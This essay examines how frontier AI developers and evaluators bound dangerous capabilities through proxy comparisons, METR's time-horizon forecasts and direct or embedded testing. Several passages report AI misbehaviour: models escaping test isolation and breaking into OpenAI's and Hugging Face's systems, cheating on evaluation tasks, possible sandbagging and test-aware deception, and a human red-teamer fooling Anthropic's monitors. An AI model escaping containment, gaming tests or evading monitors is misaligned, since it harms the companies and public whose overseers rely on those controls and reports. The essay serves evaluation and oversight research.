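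California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has a looser rule. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act does not set a multiple for what counts as substantial, but it requires large developers to explain in their own published frameworks how they decide.

### Clearing a smaller or updated model

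Google DeepMind used this method to clear Gemini 3 Flash, with the larger Gemini 3 Pro as the reference model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the earlier Gemini 3.7 Flash as the reference. Both reference models had been through the company's full tests, so each clearance was only one step away from direct evidence.

The 3.8 Flash case is harder to judge because that model improved at software engineering. Here, a direct comparison in which both models attempt the same cyber tasks with the same scaffold and number of attempts would be more convincing than a general finding of no material gain in the areas of concern. The case would be easier to accept if the model had instead improved at, say, translation.

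Tests of a large model may not bound what an attacker can do with its smaller sibling, even though the larger model does better on nearly everything. That ranking usually compares the models one attempt at a time, and an attacker may care more about cost. Suppose the large model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, and the small one in 2% of attempts at a tenth of the price. The attacker can then make ten attempts with the small model for the price of one with the large model, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. This matters most for tasks where the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, as with many software exploits. A developer can address this by comparing the two models at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of attempts.

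The smaller model may also reach people who could never have used the larger one. If the developer publishes its weights, users can fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. If the larger model was safe only because of its safeguards, comparing the two no longer helps, since they are not released under the same conditions. OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights, or allowing users to fine-tune it, as a change that can bring an existing model back within its framework, even if the model itself is unchanged.

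### When small steps add up

If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, a series of small steps could add up to a large increase without triggering a full retest. Suppose every release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the last. Relative to the last fully assessed model, the increase is 2.25-fold after two releases, about 3.4-fold after three and about fivefold after four. Anthropic's 2025 rule measured from the last fully assessed model, so it would have required a full assessment at the fourth release, whereas measuring from the previous release would never have required one.

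Measurement error makes this worse. On a 100-question benchmark where models score around 50%, two equally good models can easily differ by 10 points by chance, so a real gain of 10 points will usually not be statistically significant. After three such gains, a comparison with the original model would clearly show the 30-point improvement, even though each comparison with the previous version might have found nothing significant.

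Comparing every new version with the last fully tested model solves most of the problem. OpenAI does something similar every six months, when it checks whether abilities have changed since the last update of the report, so small changes can add up until they count as material. The baseline in Anthropic's current policy can move more easily, because it includes every model whose relevant risks the company has analysed publicly, and a system card, the document that comes with a release, can count as such an analysis. This does no harm if each card contains a thorough assessment, but if each card mostly describes how little has changed since the last one, the most recent direct evidence may be several models old.

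Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are a second protection, because they must cover every publicly available model, whether or not its release seemed significant. They limit how long small steps can accumulate, but not how far models can advance in that time. A report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could go almost seven months without being covered. If time horizons double every two months, they grow more than tenfold in seven. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together and justify the grouping, so even a Risk Report may rest partly on comparisons between models.

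A developer can also test more often as the remaining margin shrinks. Anthropic suggested in its 2023 policy that higher levels of danger might call for an evaluation at every doubling of effective compute instead of every quadrupling. This fits the view, which permits light checks only while the threshold is far away. However, the developer then saves no testing effort on the most capable models, which take longest to test.

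### A judgement in place of a number

Replacing the multiples with words such as "significantly" gives the developer more freedom. Anthropic wanted this because it found that specific methods went out of date as research advanced, and that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or give warnings too early. A fourfold increase in effective compute might be harmless in one model and important in another. A developer bound by a fixed number would have to treat both models the same way, even though a knowledgeable person could tell them apart.

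A rule for when to do further analysis can work by naming a comparison model instead of setting a numerical threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded it. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although the version number suggests a small step. Anthropic's stated reason was that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments involved were "more subjective than we would like". The company responded to the weaker evidence by doing more analysis, as the view recommends for a model near a threshold.

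The same episode shows the difficulty with relying on judgement. Judgement matters most when a model is close to a threshold, which is also when the evidence is hardest to interpret and a finding of "significantly more capable" causes the company the most delay and expense. The company's own employees make the decision, and the company wants to release the model. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

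A numerical rule gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic could admit that it had run one set of tests three days late only because its policy set a three-month interval. Under a rule that required new tests only after a significant change, nobody could find a comparable breach unless the company's judgement was plainly unreasonable. Outsiders could check the three-month interval for themselves, but they could not have verified the policy's other trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute, without data that Anthropic kept private.

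Reactions to the 2026 rewrite reflect this trade-off. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI preferred a frank account of constraints to commitments that a company will not keep. Its reviewers valued the Risk Reports for their transparency but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting", and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

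Developers could keep the freedom to skip a full retest and still make their judgements easier to check. In each model card, they could name the last model that went through the full tests, give the date of those tests, and report both models' scores on the same tasks. Readers could then see how far the new model's scores had moved from those of the fully tested model, and how many releases had passed since the last full tests.

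## The view that the next model can be bounded by a forecast

Some evaluators use forecasts to bound the abilities of future models, because a developer can't compare a new model with a tested one until the new model exists. They think AI abilities have risen regularly enough for the record of past models to bound the next ones, provided that the forecaster leaves a wide margin and watches for breaks in the trend.

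In the fullest example, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR wanted to bound the abilities of any model OpenAI might develop over the following six months, because the two dangers it was considering could arise inside the company before any release. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to keep running and evade attempts to shut them down. METR concluded that both were unlikely within six months if trends held.

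METR had made a similar claim about GPT-5 three months earlier, but it covered further development only if the improvement over GPT-5 was no larger than GPT-5's improvement over an earlier model, o3. This bound is close to circular because it assumes that the improvement will be small. METR acknowledged the problem and switched to a claim covering a period of calendar time. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in the summer of 2025 that its finding of very low sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope.

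### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's forecast extrapolates time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

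Let t be the time a human expert needs for a task and h the model's 50% horizon. The model's predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which makes b about 0.8. On that curve, the model has roughly a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour task.

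The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 75 to 350 minutes, mostly because the result depends on which tasks are in the set. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual figures, because a set that overstates one model's horizon tends to overstate the others' too. On the same 170 tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model looked like a modest improvement.

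### The evidence for a steady trend

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon among leading models doubled about every seven months. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than the other shapes it tried, including a straight line and a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date.

The trend also held through a period when some people expected it to break. In early 2025, developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* finding the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. An 8-hour horizon by August seemed possible. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps that year despite the expansion and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

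However, the pace had not been constant. Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time was around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecaster can still set an upper bound if the pace changes gradually, because the bound needs only a growth rate that the developer is unlikely to exceed.

### The forecast for OpenAI's next models

METR built its worst case in four steps:

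1. It resampled its data many times, a method called bootstrapping. Each sample gave a slightly different estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and of how fast OpenAI's models had been improving.
2. It moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release.
3. It projected each sample forward from that earlier date at the sample's own growth rate.
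4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a level that only one in forty exceeded.

The result was a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most other ways of extrapolating the trend would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its final, conservative bound.

METR then had to show that a 20-hour horizon would be safe. An agent at that level would still fail at least half the time on software projects that take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long. METR argued that agents could speed up AI research tenfold only if they did nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight, because reviewing and correcting code in detail can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Agents that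 fail this often would need too much checking to achieve that speedup.

METR also relied on agents doing worse in practice than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. Later evidence supports this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap that large leaves a lot of room for error in the forecast, at least for messy work. The gap may be much smaller for a task that resembles a benchmark, such as finding a software flaw that the agent can check for itself.

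The worst case depended on how METR scored the tests. Reviewers found that the model had cheated in 14 of 385 attempts, and METR counted those as failures. METR also found seven faulty tasks but kept them in its main estimate. It published the measured horizon under other scoring choices as well. The last column below multiplies each horizon by the same factor of about five to show roughly how far the worst case would have moved.

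| Scoring choice | Measured horizon | Rough worst case, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 2h 42m | 13h 25m |
| Leave out the seven faulty tasks | 3h 28m | 17 hours |
| Count cheating as success | about 3h 50m | 19 hours |
| Both changes | about 5h 15m | 26 hours |

The bottom row is not a better estimate, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, and because METR looked for faulty tasks only among the failures, so removing them was bound to raise the score. But the two choices together nearly double the result, which is as much as several months of progress would add.

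### What METR had to take on trust

Some of the assumptions concerned things that only OpenAI could know. METR sent the company a checklist, and OpenAI gave these assurances:

- It had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The measured abilities fitted the trend expected from the growth in effective compute, and there was no particular reason to think the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
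- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.
- It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. METR took all the assurances as true for the assessment without verifying them independently. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

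METR could test some assumptions itself. Two alternative scaffolds, including OpenAI's own Codex, seemed to do worse than METR's. Extra computing budget helped only modestly beyond a certain point. Reviewers looked for signs of sandbagging in a sample of the model's written reasoning and found none, though METR called its evidence weak. These checks mainly concern the elicitation gap, which affects the forecast's starting point.

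The growth rate was harder to check. METR noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months. It also could not rule out that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute would break the trend, so it made the whole forecast conditional on neither happening. This condition makes the forecast difficult to test. If OpenAI's next model had far exceeded 20 hours, METR could have attributed this to a breakthrough, and it had not specified in advance how large an advance would count as one.

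### OpenAI's models up to April 2026

METR's later measurements allow a partial check. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
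| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

Both OpenAI models in the table had time horizons less than half as long as METR's worst-case forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes. The margin was probably even wider, because METR had changed its tasks since making the forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a revised suite of 228 tasks on which GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. If GPT-5.4 gained as much from the revision, its horizon of 5.7 hours would have been about 3.7 hours on the old tasks.

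This success is weak evidence that the margin was wide enough, because OpenAI's public models did little to test it. A forecast with no margin, starting from 2 hours 42 minutes and using the old seven-month doubling time, would have predicted about 4 hours by March, which was roughly right.

The check is also incomplete. METR's page lists GPT-5.5 as a recent model without an estimate. More importantly, the bound was meant to cover everything OpenAI developed, including unreleased models. METR did test internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report covering mid-February to mid-March 2026. According to Metavert, METR judged that the best internal models across the four companies were probably at 16 hours or more. That is above 13 hours 25 minutes, but OpenAI's own best may have been lower.

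### Why Claude Mythos Preview is not a clean refutation

Anthropic's models improved much faster over the same months. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic later released a different one) and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's central estimate exceeded the worst case it had set for OpenAI.

The forecast used the growth rate of OpenAI's models and described only what OpenAI might build, so a model from another company can't strictly refute it. The revised tasks also make the forecast hard to compare with Mythos Preview's score of 17.4 hours. On the old tasks, that score would be about 11 hours if the new suite raised it by the same percentage as GPT-5's, or nearly 16 if the increase was only 11%, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5. Even on the new suite, the interval around the score includes values well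 below 13 hours.

METR's method would have given a much less reassuring answer if applied to Anthropic in late 2025. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval on the old tasks was already about 21 hours, so a worst case built the same way would probably have been above 20 hours before adding any growth. This counts in the method's favour, because poor measurements widen the bound instead of producing false confidence.

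Still, the dangers METR was assessing do not depend on which company builds the model. A government that had assumed the OpenAI forecast applied to all AI would have been badly prepared for the spring of 2026. To bound the abilities of the whole industry's models, a forecaster has to follow the fastest-moving developer, and one company's record may not show which developer that will be.

### When the test reaches its ceiling

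A forecast is useful only if someone can later check it. When METR made its 20-hour forecast, it estimated the limits of its own tests by constructing an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Higher scores were possible in principle, but METR had very few tasks long enough to tell a 20-hour horizon from a 30-hour one.

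The January revision raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Mythos Preview reached the limit of this suite too. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer, and METR now marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Cheating made the problem worse. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure (eWeek, 2026) and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. This choice changed the measured horizon by a factor of more than 20, up from about 1.4 in the November 2025 forecast. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research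 were also getting harder to measure.

Benchmark saturation makes a forecaster's track record hard to check. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 hours as a low guess and 40 as a high one. Within weeks METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the software forecasts already felt "much too conservative", but did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the benchmark was nearly saturated. METR's current suite cannot reliably show whether the longest horizon at the end of the year is 24 hours, 40 or far more.

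The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. For models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 165 days on the old task suite and 131 days on the new one, which raises the expected growth over six months from about 2.2-fold to 2.6-fold. For models released since 2024, the new suite gives a doubling time of 89 days, or about fourfold growth in six months.

Successive tenfold increases in an AI's time horizon may not require equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecast that includes the easy stretch may overestimate later growth,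 which is a safe mistake for an upper bound. But if there is another such stretch beyond the range of the present tests, a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in the horizon, and the bound could be too low.

### Changes in the rate of progress

A different measure suggests that the growth rate can change abruptly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to nostalgebraist, Epoch found that the leading score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering.

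After Mythos Preview, people debated whether a second acceleration had begun. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in compute. In that case, the trend would have jumped once without becoming steeper.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided much better evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, compute, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was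 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The same month, METR found a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

Doubling the pace has a large effect on a forecast because growth compounds. If time horizons would have grown 2.6-fold in six months at the old pace, they would grow nearly sevenfold at twice that pace, assuming that horizons speed up as much as the index. That growth alone would exceed the fivefold allowance in METR's worst case for OpenAI, an allowance that also had to cover measurement error and unreleased models.

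The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a lasting increase in pace, to 1.63 times the old one, also fitted quite well.

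The cause of the acceleration matters more for forecasting than the exact multiple. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If AI is responsible, a forecast that assumes a fixed doubling time will fall further behind with each generation.

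nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation. The 2024 acceleration appeared in OpenAI's models and not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. The benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning may simply have reached Anthropic later. On this account, Anthropic has moved to a faster but steady pace, and a forecaster can use its data from late 2025 onwards to project the next models.

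METR's findings are partly consistent with this, since METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, than they do now. But outsiders can't easily weigh the case for AI assistance, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. If Anthropic's pace rises further without another new training method, the rise would be hard to explain as a late benefit of reinforcement learning.

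On either explanation, a forecaster in autumn 2025 who relied only on Anthropic's record would have set the growth limit too low. OpenAI's pace had doubled the year before, so there was already evidence that growth could accelerate. Forecasters could therefore base the worst case on the sharpest acceleration at any developer, though the margin might then be too wide to reassure anyone.

Watching for trend breaks also requires data that companies keep private. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added Anthropic's newer internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump. METR's investigation also took eleven weeks, almost half of the six months that its OpenAI forecast covered. Unless evaluators have continuous access, much of a forecast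 period may be over before they can establish that the forecast's growth rate was wrong.

### When a forecast triggers safeguards

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. The company's August 2026 risk report treated its models as below that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that the threshold already looked crossed.

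On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies to an acceleration that the company observes or expects.

A forecast used to prepare safeguards needs much less precision than one used to show that a model will be safe. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of either 1.3 or 3 times. With that much uncertainty, a developer can hardly show that its next model will stay below a threshold, but it may have ample reason to prepare for a model that crosses it. If the forecast proves too high, the developer will have put safeguards in place earlier than necessary, whereas an upper bound that proves too low leaves a dangerous model without them.

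## The view that only tests of the system itself count

Some evaluators want tests of the system itself and would not accept a forecast, or any other proxy result, as evidence that the system is safe. They can still value forecasts for planning, as METR does. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends both earlier testing and better forecasting.

### The case against proxies

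When a company puts a model to use, it is deciding about one set of weights, with particular tools, inside a particular organisation. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For instance, a company's monitors may not cover every copy of the model in use, and tests of an older model can't reveal that. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the broadcaster Rob Wiblin similarly says that tests of a model's abilities and character leave out its opportunities to cause harm, which depend on the company's security.

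A developer may also rely on a proxy argument before discovering that it was wrong. Barnett and Thiergart raised this problem, warning that a dangerous ability might appear between two scheduled tests. METR adds that developers can't fully undo some mistakes. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its own staff from using it, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them.

Whoever chooses the proxy may have an interest in the result. In September 2026 more than a hundred people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators that AI companies do not own, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. The letter is about evaluators, but an interested party making a proxy argument has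 even more to choose, including the reference model, the benchmarks and how large a gain counts as material. Each choice can be defensible and still favour release. Outsiders sometimes read the same evidence less favourably than the developer does, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's August risk report.

### The Hugging Face incident

Apollo Research's main example is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model it used only internally. The harm arose before any final version existed, so Apollo Research concludes that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem.

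The incident is a good argument for testing earlier, but the harm happened during a direct test. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do. To run such a test safely, a developer has to decide beforehand how strong the isolation must be. That requires estimating the untested system's abilities from earlier models or a forecast.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI also saw its own models escaping their isolated test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. The company did not act on this direct evidence in time, so more testing would not necessarily have prevented the breach.

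### Testing every version in use

Testing a model just before its public release is too late if harm can arise inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Employees might misuse a powerful model, or the model might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. METR therefore wants developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It points out that society already requires strict security from people who study dangerous pathogens, long before they have a product to release.

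Wiblin says the law does not yet meet this demand, because the transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union cover models only once companies start selling them to the public. Constantin notes that the European rules may not cover the research model in the Hugging Face incident.

Delaying only the public release does not solve the problem. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from the AI Futures Project, argues that this is risky unless the company also delays development and internal use. Its example is Anthropic, which kept Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months.

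### Continuous access for outsiders

A company may use many versions of a model in a year, and an outside evaluator who visits before each release will miss most of them. Apollo Research therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company and have the same access as its employees. The leaders of several AI companies endorsed the idea in September 2026. Two months later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

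Supporters have also set out how this should work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for protection against retaliation and for prompt, unfiltered communication with company boards. That would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where people inside the company saw a warning sign but the tests continued.

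The terms of access have varied even at a single company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. About two weeks later, METR published a review of another section of the same report, for which it had extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from that review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

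Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This could also make proxy arguments more trustworthy, because an embedded evaluator could check a claim of "no material gain" by running both models, or compare a forecast with the company's unreleased results. Continuous access is therefore useful even to people who think proxies are often good enough.

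### A waiting period for each checkpoint

Access achieves less if staff start relying on a model before the evaluators have finished. To prevent this, Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers file each checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. The company could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing during a waiting period, which would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90.

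The developer could keep training during the wait. Wang considered blocking training too, but thought it would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early.

Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep using the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock count this against the proposal, since Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but it also means that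 a company could take time for testing without losing much progress.

Wang lists several possible starting points for the wait, including the filing of any checkpoint "sufficiently similar / representative" to the one the company eventually uses. Suppose the wait is 10 days, and a company files a checkpoint, trains it for another 10 days, and then uses the newer version. The company has obeyed the rule, but no one has tested the version in use. All the evidence for its safety comes from the earlier checkpoint, which is a proxy, so someone still has to judge whether that checkpoint was similar enough to be representative.

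Wang prefers a stricter rule, in which the wait applies to the exact weights that the company will use. But even this rule covers a model family only if one of its checkpoints is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. Determining this requires the same kind of comparison with an already tested model that supporters of light checks recommend. Wang would penalise developers who wrongly claim that a model is exempt, which would discourage careless comparisons, but developers would still need to compare the models.

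A hash also identifies only the weights. If the developer gives the model a better scaffold, the hash stays the same even though the system may be able to do much more. The number of checkpoints is also a problem. A developer that filed one checkpoint a week under a 90-day wait would have about thirteen under test at any time. Its testers would probably study a few thoroughly and check the rest for differences, so they would be using proxies again.

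### METR's tests of internal models

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures.

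According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of METR's access allowed it to set this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. For example, METR learned from information about the models' design that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. An outsider with only a public model would have had to assume this.

Some of the evidence still came from a human proxy. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. However, METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR inferred that current models would have great difficulty defeating the monitors. The human proxy was stronger than the models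 here, because METR had found the models weak at stealth and strategic judgement.

METR's executive summary does not give the size of the gap between internal and public models, but METR's later data on Anthropic allow a rough comparison. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated that the gap averaged about five points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index from late February to late September 2026. Anyone who judged Anthropic's internal models by its public ones in those months would have underestimated them. Brinton proposes removing the gap by allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own research.

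The companies took part in METR's exercise voluntarily. They could redact non-public information, and they could withdraw without public notice until they had approved such information for the report. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. A developer's interests can therefore influence a direct test through the terms of access, even when nobody has to choose a proxy.

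### What direct tests leave open

Evaluators who test the target itself no longer have to allow for how much more capable it may be than the proxy, but they still have to allow for abilities the test failed to elicit. A direct test therefore still gives only a lower bound on what the system can do.

The elicitation gap may be larger for the target than for a weaker proxy. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of deception might recognise a test, appear harmless, and behave differently once in use. *we need 3rd party training run assessments* argues for inspecting intermediate checkpoints in case they reveal scheming that the final one conceals. An earlier version that is worse at hiding its aims may provide better evidence about the finished model than tests of the finished model itself.

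Test results also go out of date. The AI Security Institute suggests retesting after significant changes, such as new tools or fine-tuning for a particular field, and after outside advances that let users get more from a model. A developer that insisted on direct evidence for every system in use would have to retest an unchanged model whenever someone published a better scaffold.

New versions can appear faster than evaluators can test them. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European code of practice. That is longer than the gap between Google DeepMind's Flash releases in the summer of 2026. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, described models from a period that ended on 16 March, so readers had to extrapolate to the models in use when it came out. METR expected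 rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

Thorough tests are also expensive. One evaluator told Axios that responsibly testing whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessments particularly valuable for models near or past a capability threshold. Concentrating on those models would save effort, but someone would first have to identify them, probably with lighter tests. Direct tests also cannot help a developer decide whether to build a model.

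### Where the three views disagree

People in all three groups would prefer results from the target if they could get them in time. They disagree about what to do without those results. Part of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept, but much of it depends on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Can developers predict a large model's dangerous abilities from smaller models trained the same way? Forecasts from small models depend on this, and sceptics expect some abilities to appear only at larger scales.
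- How much can a model change after its developer tests a checkpoint? Light checks assume that any important change will show up in a quick comparison. Critics of OpenAI's o1 system card doubted that results from earlier versions described the released model.
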